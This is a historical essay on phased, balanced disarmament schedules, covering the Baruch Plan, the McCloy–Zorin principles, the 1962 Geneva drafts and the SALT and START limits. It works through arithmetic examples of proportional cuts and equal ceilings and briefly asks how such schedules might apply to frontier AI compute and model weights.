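# Who disarms first: balanced, phased reduction schedules in arms control and their use for frontier AI

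## The dispute over who disarms first

A disarmament agreement needs a timetable as well as a final number of weapons. A state that gives up weapons or admits foreign inspectors before its rival does must rely for a while on the rival's good faith, and few governments accept that willingly. A *sequencing dispute* is a disagreement over which party must disarm, or accept inspection, first. Negotiators have tried to avoid such disputes with schedules that divide the agreement into steps small enough for each side to risk. The first sequencing dispute over nuclear weapons began in June 1946, and the two sides argued for more than three years without agreeing on an order.

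In January 1946 the United Nations created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to remove atomic bombs, which only the United States had, from national armaments. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, who had served American presidents since the First World War, presented the American plan. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working, with penalties for violators that no country could veto. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech.

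Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order five days later. He was still defending his draft convention two years later, when he read out its terms at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). States would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making and storing them, and destroy all stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention's entry into force. International control would follow. Gromyko argued that control has no purpose until states have agreed on what they are controlling.

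American officials worried about the period in which they would have no bombs and no reliable inspectors. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent much of its army home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the United States gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviet Union would gain the advantage. A study that the US House of Representatives printed in 1972 sets out this reasoning and quotes a letter in which President Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

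Under the Baruch Plan, the new authority's first job would be to find and control the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign surveyors well before the United States gave up its bombs. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly in October 1946 that the plan was a device for keeping the American nuclear monopoly, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts. Soviet diplomats kept asking what assurance they had that the United States would ever give up the bombs.

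They had some grounds for asking. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the March 1946 study behind Baruch's plan, notes that the American atomic plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition. If the plan broke down midway, it says in the text preserved by Atomic Archive, the United States would be "in a favorable position". The covering letter, which the Nuclear Museum also reproduces, leaves open how long the United States would go on making bombs after the authority started work.

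In private the American delegation was no more definite. According to the US State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Admiral Turner reminded his colleagues that August that they had made no firm commitment to destroy the bombs. General Ridgway thought the United States should give them up only after every nation had proved its good faith through every stage, and General Groves, who had run the bomb project, put the minimum length of the stages at five years. Baruch's deputy John Hancock recognized that the United States could not be the sole judge of when to give up the bombs, so the treaty would have to list the conditions and name who would decide whether the parties had met them.

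A better timetable probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The American ambassador in Moscow suspected bad faith from the start. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) called Gromyko's proposal disingenuous and thought it obscured the basic issue, inspection. The record of 1946 is consistent with the sequencing dispute being both a real obstacle and a convenient one. When the Commission voted on its report at the end of the year, ten members supported the American approach and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

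In 1947 the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant, since the fuel inside a dismantled weapon can go into a new one. By 1948 the dispute had narrowed, and both sides were talking about prohibition and control taking effect at the same time. A critic of the Soviet plan in that year's UN General Assembly debate wanted the two enforced together, and an account held by the National Library of New Zealand records a Soviet offer to impose them together. But giving both obligations legal effect on the same day would still have left most of the gap between disarmament and working controls. On Gromyko's timetable the bombs would be gone in three months, while on Groves's the control system needed at least five years.

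By the autumn of 1949 the Soviet Union had the bomb too. At the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949), the American delegate John Hickerson promised that nuclear fuel would leave American weapons at exactly the same moment as it left "the atomic weapon or weapons" of the Soviet Union. Vladimír Clementis of Czechoslovakia replied that the majority was still avoiding any commitment on when or how the ban would come. Hickerson's formula also did not cover how many weapons each side would give up at each date, which two states with unequal arsenals have to settle as well as who moves first.

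### The parts of a schedule

By 1955 the negotiators were comparing whole timetables, which mostly covered soldiers and conventional arms but also included nuclear weapons. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) sets the Western and Soviet timetables side by side and gives real examples of most of the mechanisms that later schedules use.

A *stage*, called a "phase" in some treaties, is a dated part of a schedule with its own required reductions. A *gate* is a condition, usually verified completion of the previous stage, that the parties must meet before the next stage begins. Both plans of 1955 cut conventional forces in two stages. The Western governments wanted a gate, so that the next stage would begin only when the control body reported that it could, and any dates were tentative. The Soviet government wanted the next stage to begin after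 six to twelve months, whatever the inspectors had found.

The choice between a gate and a calendar matters because a gate gives somebody the power to stop the process. The majority on the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the Commission to certify each stage. In the American delegation's private meeting of August 1946, General Kenney preferred the UN's Military Staff Committee because, according to the minutes, it reported to the Security Council, so the veto would survive. A calendar removes this power, but it also removes the protection against a rival that has not done what it promised.

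A *freeze* halts additions or improvements at present levels, before any reduction. In 1955 both sides were willing to begin with a freeze on forces and military spending, but they disagreed over the base date and whether to include armaments. The date mattered because a later one would favor a state that had enlarged its army in the meantime. For the same reason, a schedule needs a *baseline declaration*, the first exchange of data on holdings, against which the parties measure later cuts. The closest equivalent in Baruch's plan was the world survey of uranium and thorium.

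*Breakout* means abandoning restraint, openly or secretly, to gain a lead before the other side can respond. Baruch guessed that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Soviet negotiators had long demanded a simple ban, but in May 1955 they conceded that a state could hide nuclear weapons from any inspector.

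The remaining terms describe how to treat arsenals of different sizes:

- A *proportional cut* is a reduction by the same percentage for every party, which preserves the ratio between them. The Soviet Union proposed to cut the great powers' forces by one-third in 1948, as the agenda of the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) shows, and proposed a one-third cut in manpower again in 1955.
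- An *equal ceiling* is the same final limit for all parties, which obliges the larger holder to cut more. The Western plan of 1955 put the United States, the Soviet Union and China under a common limit of 1 to 1.5 million men, with 650,000 each for Britain and France.
- *Levelling out* means ordering the reductions so that the larger holder comes down towards the smaller one before both reach zero.

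States can also write inequality into the final limits. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain limited Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of theirs. *The Purposes of Arms Control* cites this as an example of states using arms control to seek an advantage.

### 900 weapons against 300

Suppose State A has 900 weapons, State B has 300, and both have agreed to reach zero in three periods. The table shows three schedules. The ratio is A's stock divided by B's, and the gap is A's stock minus B's.

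| Schedule | Measure | Start | After period 1 | After period 2 | After period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numerical cuts of 100 | A / B | 900 / 300 | 800 / 200 | 700 / 100 | 600 / 0 |
| | Ratio | 3 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 7 to 1 | undefined |
| | Gap | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Proportional cuts | A / B | 900 / 300 | 600 / 200 | 300 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| | Ratio | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | none left |
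| | Gap | 600 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Levelling out | A / B | 900 / 300 | 600 / 300 | 300 / 300 | 0 / 0 |
| | Ratio | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | none left |
| | Gap | 600 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Equal numerical cuts work out badly, although they sound fair. By the end of the third period, B has disarmed completely while A still holds 600 weapons and would need six more periods at the same pace to reach zero. Because the difference between their arsenals stays at 600 throughout those three periods, A could use correct arithmetic to claim that neither side had gained anything.

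Proportional cuts bring both states to zero together only because each cut is a third of the *original* stock. If each state instead gave up a third of whatever it had left, A would go from 900 to 600, 400 and 267, and B from 300 to 200, 133 and 89, and neither would ever reach zero. A schedule of one-third cuts must therefore specify the stock from which the third is calculated, which is another use for the baseline declaration.

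A's stockpile falls from 900 weapons to 600, 300 and then 0 under both proportional cuts and levelling out. The schedules differ only for B, which gives up 100 weapons in every period under proportional cuts but keeps all 300 until the last period under levelling out. To A, levelling out looks like a repeat of the 1946 quarrel, because A must destroy 600 weapons before B destroys any.

Whether a schedule gives one side an advantage depends on whether advantage is measured by the ratio between the two arsenals or by the gap. After the second period of proportional cuts, A has 300 weapons and the other side has 100. The ratio is the same as at the start, but A has lost two-thirds of its lead. Which measure is correct depends on what the weapons are for.

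If A plans to destroy B's weapons in a first strike and needs two of its own for each target, it would use 600 at the start and have 300 left. After two rounds of equal numerical cuts, it would use 200 and have 500 left, so A is better placed to strike even though the gap between the arsenals is unchanged. If B instead cares only about keeping enough weapons to retaliate, say 150, both equal numerical and proportional cuts take it below that number after the second period, while levelling out keeps it above until the final period. The no-advantage principle, the rule that no state may gain a military advantage at any stage of disarmament, therefore settles little until the parties agree on what to measure.

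Hidden weapons complicate all three schedules. If B leaves 30 weapons out of its baseline declaration, they hardly matter while A has 900, but at the end of a proportional or levelling schedule they are the only weapons either state has. Breakout becomes more tempting as the declared totals fall, which is one reason the last period is harder to agree on than the first.

### The same question for AI

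Writers on AI have looked back to 1946 for guidance, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* reviews the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons on governing powerful technologies. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on *AI chips*, specialised processors that carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and *effective compute* adjusts that number for better algorithms, which get more capability from the same number of operations. Training produces *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. A schedule like the one for States A and B needs a unit that both sides accept, a baseline that each can check, and cuts that neither can secretly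 undo. Could the United States and China, or the companies that build these models, find all of these in chips, compute or weights, and who would have to go first?

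## The McCloy–Zorin principles and the rival disarmament plans of 1962

Britain and France tried to get past the deadlock of 1946 by dividing both sides of the bargain into parts and alternating them. They submitted a memorandum to a UN disarmament subcommittee in London on 11 June 1954, and Selwyn Lloyd, the British minister of state, explained it to Parliament later that month (Hansard 1954). An international control organ would be in position before any state disarmed. States would then make half of their agreed cuts in conventional forces and stop manufacturing nuclear weapons. Last, they would make the other half of the conventional cuts and destroy all nuclear weapons. The control organ would set the timing.

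The order suited the West, which would keep its existing bombs until the Soviet army had begun to shrink. In exchange, the Soviet Union would get a halt to bomb production well before the end of the process. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss any of this unless the West first accepted an immediate, unsupervised ban on the use of nuclear weapons. Lloyd complained that when the delegate talked of establishing a control organ, he meant only opening negotiations about its powers.

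Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, told Parliament in October that the Soviet position had changed on 30 September, according to Hansard. The Soviet Union now wanted nuclear weapons eliminated when the second of two rounds of conventional cuts began, while the West wanted them eliminated when that round ended. In April 1955 Britain and France offered to start eliminating them once states had made three-quarters of the conventional cuts (Hansard, 1955). In May the Soviet Union accepted the Western timing but not Western ideas about inspection, Clemens and Griffiths report. That September the United States put a reservation on everything it had proposed before the summer's summit conference, and the near-agreement on timing failed.

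### The Joint Statement of 20 September 1961

In September 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, proposed at the UN that all states disarm completely within four years. Under his plan they would disband their armed forces in the second stage and destroy their nuclear weapons in the third. In June 1960 he reversed the order and put missiles and bombers first. Clemens and Griffiths judge that both versions would have radically altered the military balance, in one direction or the other. Talks on the two versions collapsed in June 1960 when the Soviet bloc walked out.

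John McCloy, President Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet representative at the UN, spent the summer of 1961 looking for principles on which talks could resume. McCloy's opening draft, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, said that disarmament should at no time "adversely affect the security of any State". By the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 428 to USUN, September 2*, the test had become whether any state could gain a military advantage. The June test required only that a state be as safe as before, however its rival had fared, while the September test compared the state with its rival.

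Washington was not sure it wanted an agreement. East Germany had just built the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear tests, and the September telegram warned that agreed principles would be "a sham rather than reality". The negotiators still reached an agreement, and on 20 September 1961 Zorin and the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, sent the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* to the UN General Assembly. The fifth of its eight paragraphs contains the no-advantage principle, that states should balance all measures so that at no stage "could any State or group of States gain military advantage" and security is equal for all. The words "group of States" extended the principle to the two alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, as well as their leading members.

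The fourth paragraph calls for disarmament in stages, each with a time limit. Before starting a new stage, the parties would review the previous one and decide that everyone had carried out the required measures, that inspectors had verified them, and that any extra inspection for the new stage was ready to operate. As concessions, the United States accepted time limits and the goal of complete disarmament, and the Soviet Union dropped its demand that each stage follow the last automatically.

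A time limit for each stage can conflict with the requirement that inspectors be satisfied before the next stage begins. If time runs out and they are still not satisfied, either the deadline has to move or the next stage has to start without their approval. McCloy and Zorin did not settle which should happen, or say which body would decide.

Under the paragraph on verification, inspectors would have unrestricted access, without veto, to all places "as necessary for the ...". The extent of control would depend on the measures in each stage. McCloy had wanted to add a sentence requiring inspectors to confirm that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage". Zorin refused that sentence but accepted the rest of the American text.

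On 18 September, McCloy and his fellow negotiator Arthur Dean advised Kennedy in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* to drop the sentence. They argued that after Zorin had accepted so much American language, a refusal would look like a pretext for avoiding agreement. The Soviet side had agreed to leave the question open without prejudice to either position, and the United States could protect its own position by restating it in a memorandum, its disarmament plan, public speeches and a letter to Zorin. They also wanted to tell the press that disarmament was not imminent.

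McCloy sent the letter on 20 September, the day the statement came out. He called the inspection of retained forces "a key element in the United States position". Zorin replied the same day and did not concede the point, and in November he and Stevenson argued it in public speeches. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961) summarizes both speeches.

Stevenson complained that states could "disarm in public while remaining perfectly free to rearm in private". If a state declares 1,000 missiles and destroys 300 in front of inspectors, the inspectors know that 300 are gone, but not whether the state has 700 left or 1,200, or whether a factory elsewhere is replacing those destroyed. Nobody can verify the declared total without some check on what remains.

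Zorin answered that control should apply to disarmament and not to the weapons a state still held, since inspecting those would help an aggressor. Khrushchev had explained the reasoning to McCloy in July, according to the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). If inspectors went everywhere before disarmament began, he said, the Americans might look over Soviet forces, revise their view of the balance and abandon disarmament. He said he would let nobody near Soviet missiles while the United States kept bases abroad.

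Both arguments had some merit. A state whose missiles are hard to find has some protection against a first strike, and it would lose that protection once inspectors arrived, perhaps years before its rival's missiles were gone. The two governments had the same dispute in 1946, and they had agreed on the principles by leaving it out.

### Two drafts in Geneva

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament met in Geneva on 14 March 1962, though France did not attend. The Soviet Union presented a draft treaty the next day, reproduced in Zorin and Dean's *Report to the United Nations Disarmament Commission* (1962). The United States followed on 18 April with an outline, published as the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962). Both governments copied the no-advantage principle into their texts almost word for word, and both required a decision that states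 had completed one stage before the next could begin.

| | American outline | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Three years, three more years, then a period to be agreed | Four years in all, of which 15 months for the first stage |
| First stage: missiles, bombers and other delivery vehicles | 30% cut in each category | Complete elimination |
| First stage: foreign bases | No cut | Complete elimination, with all troops sent home |
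| First stage: armed forces | 2.1 million each for the two powers | 1.7 million each |
| First stage: nuclear warheads | No cut, but an end to making nuclear material for weapons | No cut |
| Second stage | Half of the remaining arms and forces; first cuts in bases; a start on dismantling warheads | All nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons; forces down to 1 million each |
| Third stage | Everything except forces for internal order | Everything except lightly armed police |

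The American outline proposed proportional cuts. A country starting with 100 bombers of a given type would have 70 after three years, 35 after six and none at the end. In the first three-year stage, the cuts would come in yearly steps, each a tenth of the original stock. In the first part of each year, a state would put the weapons due for elimination into depots under international supervision, and in the second part it would destroy them or convert them to peaceful use. The weapons would therefore be out of service for some months but still exist, which would limit what either side could lose if the other failed to make its own cuts.

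States could keep producing some arms in the first stage if they destroyed enough old ones to meet the target. For large aircraft and longer-range missiles, they also had to cut total "destructive capability" by 10 percent a year, so that no state could scrap three small missiles and build a single huge one. The clause gives no formula for calculating destructive capability.

The Americans offered a compromise on inspection. Each state would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons each zone held, without saying where. Other states would then pick a few zones at a time for inspection, and the host would have to reveal exact locations in a zone only after it was picked. Inspected zones would stay open, and by the end of the last stage inspectors would have covered the whole country. If there were ten zones and inspectors opened three of them in the first stage, a state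 that hid missiles in one zone would run a 30 percent risk of discovery (more, if its rivals had an idea where to look), while 70 percent of its territory stayed closed. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal because it still involved inspection before disarmament, which it considered espionage.

The Soviet draft would have eliminated all missiles, bombers, submarines and launch pads first. Khrushchev had pointed out to McCloy that nuclear bombs are easy to hide but that a state cannot throw them by hand, so a hidden stock of warheads would be of little use without the means to deliver them. The draft would have removed foreign bases at the same time as the missiles, because the United States had bases abroad and the Soviet Union, according to Zorin, had none.

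Each government could therefore call its own draft balanced. Under the American draft, both sides would have given up the same share of every kind of major weapon. Under the Soviet draft, both would have lost the means of nuclear attack within 15 months, and neither would have kept troops outside its own borders.

Each side could also show that the other's draft broke the no-advantage principle. In November 1961, Zorin had already objected that an earlier version of the American plan would cut missiles, the Soviet Union's main defence, while leaving American bases intact. The 1962 outline still left the bases alone until the second stage, which could not begin until all "militarily significant" states, presumably including China, had joined. Disarmament might therefore have stopped for good after the first stage, with 70 percent of the missiles and all of the bases still in place.

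The American objection was just as strong. The Soviet draft would remove the main American and British means of deterrence in the first stage. It would also send American soldiers home across the Atlantic, while Soviet soldiers leaving East Germany would still be on the same continent as the countries NATO existed to defend.

The two sides made progress where they disagreed only about numbers. In July 1962 the Soviet Union accepted cuts of 30, 35 and 35 percent in conventional arms, although it wanted to apply them to every weapon, including small arms that inspectors could not realistically count. Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, offered to extend the schedule from four years to five and to accept a limit of 1.9 million troops, halfway between the two proposals. The Soviet troop figure had included civilian employees, while the American one covered only uniformed personnel. Meeting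 halfway could not resolve the dispute over missiles and bases, because the two sides disagreed about which kind of strength to give up first.

Gromyko made his most important concession on 21 September 1962, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep "an agreed, strictly limited number" of intercontinental missiles, along with anti-missile and anti-aircraft missiles, on their own territory until the end of the second stage. Scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of East–West meetings on arms control, had suggested such a "nuclear umbrella" two years earlier.

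In effect Gromyko was proposing an equal ceiling at a low level. This answered the objection that the Soviet draft would remove deterrence all at once, but it would also have ended the United States' lead in missiles and bombers early on. According to another United Nations record from 1962, the Soviets argued that the Americans had several thousand delivery vehicles and that a 30 percent cut would scarcely affect their ability to launch a surprise attack. Only a year before, Zorin had told the same committee that the Soviet Union was ahead in delivery vehicles.

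Hidden missiles matter more as declared forces shrink, so Gromyko's offer required inspections of retained weapons, which his government had refused. Western diplomats tried to find out how many missiles he had in mind and who would check them. When the committee met again in November, the Soviet delegate told them to accept the idea in principle before discussing details.

### Measuring an advantage

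American officials disagreed about what would count as an advantage. In July 1963 the heads of the agencies concerned met to discuss, among other things, how to answer Gromyko. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals* records the argument. One proposal would have cut nuclear delivery vehicles by 50 to 75 percent. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, objected that it would waste American nuclear superiority without getting a substantial cut in Soviet conventional strength in return. Adrian Fisher of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that the conventional gap looked much smaller if one compared NATO with the Warsaw Pact instead of the United States with the Soviet Union. McNamara and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought Soviet superiority had hardly changed.

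McNamara suggested cutting conventional and nuclear arms by the same percentage. Fisher answered that a 30 percent cut in conventional arms might hurt the United States more, because the Soviet Union had more weapons in reserve. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, worried that cuts by category could leave the Soviet Union with enormous destructive power in a few large missiles. Carl Kaysen of the White House staff then asked whether McNamara would accept a 50 percent cut in strategic weapons if it came with a 30 percent cut in conventional ones, but McNamara did not drop his objections.

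An example shows why the rate mattered. Suppose State A has 900 missiles and 1 million soldiers, and State B has 300 missiles and 3 million soldiers. If a missile is worth *w* soldiers, A's total strength is 900*w* + 1,000,000 and B's is 300*w* + 3,000,000. The totals are equal when *w* is about 3,300, so A is stronger at any higher rate and B is stronger at any lower one.

If both states cut everything by 30 percent, both totals fall by 30 percent. The ratio between them stays the same whatever a missile is worth, so the two states never have to agree on *w*. That is the best argument for the American method. If a stage instead removes all the missiles and leaves the armies alone, B ends up with three times A's strength. B could compensate A with extra cuts in its army, but the two states would have to agree on *w* to work out how large those cuts should be.

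The American outline did not apply its method of proportional cuts consistently. It left out bases in the first stage and set an equal ceiling on soldiers instead of cutting them proportionally. Military strength is also not just the sum of weapons and troops, because a missile's value depends on how many missiles the other side has and whether they can be found, and a division's value depends on which side of the Atlantic it is on.

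Mistrust made agreement on a rate even less likely. McNamara told the meeting that the Soviet emphasis on cutting strategic weapons first "automatically caused him to question whether it was in our interest". A better formula will not help much if one side distrusts a proposal because the other side made it.

The principle can reasonably be defended, because a standard too vague to rank two moderate plans can still rule out extreme ones. It was incompatible with the immediate, unsupervised ban that the Soviet Union had demanded in 1954, and with Khrushchev's 1959 plan, under which a state with nuclear weapons would keep them after its neighbors had disbanded their armies. It also gave each government a text it could hold the other to. Zorin's complaint about bases had force because the United States had agreed to balance at every stage, and Gromyko, by proposing his umbrella, tacitly admitted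 that the first Soviet draft had failed the same test.

But the principle constrained the two sides' arguments more than their disarmament plans. Six months after agreeing to it, the Soviet Union proposed to abolish every nuclear missile within 15 months. Clemens and Griffiths think that Moscow put forward its comprehensive plans of 1957 to 1962 mainly as propaganda and did not expect serious negotiations on them. American officials had similar motives. McCloy and Dean had recommended the Joint Statement partly because it would break the "Soviet monopoly on general and complete disarmament", and McNamara complained in 1963 that officials were spending too much time on proposals with only propaganda value. It is therefore hard to say how the principle would have worked between governments that meant to disarm.

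The wording of the Joint Statement long outlasted the plans. The UN Secretariat's *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977), a collection of the documents that states cited most often, reprinted it for delegates preparing a special session on disarmament. When the session met the following year, member states agreed in the *Final Document of the Tenth Special Session of the General Assembly* that no state or group of states should "obtain advantages over others at any stage". They dropped the Joint Statement's word "military" and added that the objective at each stage should be "undiminished security at the lowest possible level of armaments and military forces".

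The addition brought back McCloy's test of June 1961, and the two tests can lead to different conclusions. A state that cuts its larger arsenal to match its rival's gives up its lead, but it may be as secure as before. The General Assembly put both tests in the same paragraph and did not say which should prevail. It also noted that nobody had held negotiations leading to a treaty on general and complete disarmament for more than a decade.

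## SALT and START: from a freeze to equal ceilings

In January 1964, within two years of the Geneva drafts, President Lyndon Johnson offered the Soviet Union a verified freeze on strategic delivery vehicles, the long-range missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. This proposal was much smaller than the earlier drafts and would not have required either side to destroy anything. *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (Johnson, 1964) still named the "ultimate abolition of weapons and war" as a goal.

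The freeze would also have left the United States with several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates objected that it meant inspection without disarmament, much as Zorin had in 1961. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Actions*, the heads of the American agencies still disagreed in June 1964 about which controls to put on launchers, how far to restrict research and prototype tests, which anti-missile systems to include, and whether spot inspections needed aerial surveillance. Britain was willing to explore the idea, but in late July a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that there was no progress "because the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard, 1964).

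The Soviet Union benefited from refusing a freeze. The United States stopped adding land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967, but the Soviet Union kept building them and by 1972 had about 50 percent more than the United States.

### The freeze of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defenses, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers (silos on land and tubes on submarines) for five years while the two governments negotiated a more complete agreement. The figures below come from the official American account in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021).

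| Launchers, built or under construction | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 (estimate) |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |

Either side could build up to its higher submarine limit, but only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers. The totals would therefore hardly change, and the Soviet Union would keep a lead of about 650 launchers, or 1.4 to 1.

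The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, and the United States could deliver more of them per launcher. It had started fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. American MIRVs entered service on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971. The Soviet Union followed on land in 1974 and at sea only in 1979, according to *Negotiating Primacy* in the *Texas National Security Review*. Later treaty rules counted ten warheads for each Poseidon submarine missile, so a submarine with sixteen tubes could carry 160 warheads while using only sixteen launchers.

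The freeze also left out bombers, where the United States was well ahead, and mobile land-based missiles, which neither side had yet deployed. Each side could finish the launchers it had under construction. So much of what the two governments wanted to build over the next five years was still legal, which probably explains why they could agree on this freeze and not on Johnson's. Admiral Thomas Moorer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried about the imbalance in launchers. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), a film opposing the next treaty, he recalled that he supported the agreement because President Nixon had committed to modernizing American forces.

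Counting launchers also avoided the old dispute over admitting foreign inspectors, because satellites could photograph silos and submarine yards. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification" or to hide launchers from them. But satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so launcher counts were a poor measure of strength even though they were the easiest to verify.

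The baseline was also weak, because the text contains no number for land-based missiles and the Soviet figure of 1,618 was an American estimate. The agreement barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but the delegations could not agree on what counted as heavy, so the United States announced its own definition. The Soviet Union announced that it could build more submarines if America's NATO allies did. The United States rejected this claim, although the Joint Statement of 1961 had extended the no-advantage principle to groups of states.

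William Van Cleave, who had advised the American delegation, told the Senate in July 1972 that the agreement's defenders were using a flattering comparison (testimony reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). They compared the agreed levels with what the Soviet Union would probably have built in five years without an agreement, and on that basis the freeze had halted Soviet momentum. He argued that they ignored the levels at the start of the talks. In 1969 the Soviet Union had only been drawing level in launchers, but it was well ahead by the time the freeze took effect. Both comparisons were accurate. The dispute was over which base date to use, as it had been in 1955, but this time the Soviet Union had been able to add launchers during the talks.

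### The freeze campaign of the 1980s

In the early 1980s the demand for a freeze came from the American public. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, drafted a call in 1980 for both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution for a mutual freeze by 278 votes to 149. The Soviet government had proposed its own freeze in the summer of 1982, at the opening of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). *Negotiating Primacy* lists the terms as a ban on long-range cruise missiles, a limit of four to six on each side's newest submarines, and a limit of 1,800 delivery vehicles.

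By then it was hard to say which side was ahead. The Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, which could lift heavier payloads. But it kept about 75 percent of its strategic warheads on those missiles, mostly in fixed silos that an accurate American warhead could destroy. The United States kept 24 percent on land and 50 percent on submarines, which are hard to find. President Reagan argued that a freeze would reward the Soviet buildup and stop the United States from replacing aging weapons. Soviet planners worried about an American first strike. By 1979 only about 300 of their land-based missiles could have survived one, less than half of the 650 in some American estimates.

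Reagan objected to a freeze mainly because of its effect over the coming decade. It would have stopped the MX missile, the Trident II submarine missile, new cruise missiles and the stealth bomber, all of which were in development. When the Soviet Union objected in 1964, it had a large missile program about to deliver new missiles. In both cases, the government that objected expected to gain most from the next few years, whatever the current totals were.

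The campaign did not win a freeze, but it pushed Reagan towards proposing reductions. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told him in April 1982 that they needed a dramatic proposal "to reverse the momentum of the peace movement". On 9 May, Reagan proposed that both sides cut their missile warheads by at least a third, to equal levels, and put no more than half of the remainder on land-based missiles. A second phase would equalize *throw-weight*, the total payload a side's missiles can lift. Internal papers also left any limits on bombers and cruise missiles to that phase.

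This order started with the weapons in which the Soviet Union was strongest and left the American bombers for later. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, called it "one-sided". In 1962 the Soviet draft had likewise scheduled the rival's strengths, overseas bases and bombers, for early removal.

### The Jackson amendment and Vladivostok

Equal levels had been the declared American aim since 1972. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, distrusted the SALT agreements but could not defeat them. He instead proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty whose limits on American intercontinental forces would be no lower than those on Soviet forces. The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 on 11 September 1972.

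Jackson's definition of equality changed during the debate, according to the statements Michael Krepon collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009). On 3 August Jackson wanted equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. By 11 August he also wanted the launcher count to reflect throw-weight, which helped the American case because Soviet missiles were bigger. On 7 September he added intercontinental bombers, which weakened that case. Krepon thinks the amendment was meant to be almost impossible to oppose and would let Jackson judge whatever treaty came next.

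The Nixon administration had defended the 1972 agreement by pointing to American warheads, bombers, overseas bases and technology. Jackson replied that "technology cannot substitute for numbers", according to a Baltimore Sun editorial in the Congressional Record (1972). In the Senate, the administration then accepted numerical equality as its goal, while a Pentagon spokesman said that because the agreements ruled out superiority in numbers, "we are recommending technological superiority".

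In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings for the next treaty. Each side could have 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, this time including bombers, and could fit MIRVs to 1,320 of its missiles. Brezhnev gave up his demand to count American aircraft based in Europe. In return, Ford stopped insisting on cuts in the largest Soviet missiles.

The SALT II treaty, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, kept the ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles but required it to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The two governments also exchanged figures for their forces, which provided a proper baseline that the Interim Agreement had lacked. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 delivery vehicles and the United States 2,283. To reach 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 and the United States 33, which it could have taken from bombers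 already in storage.

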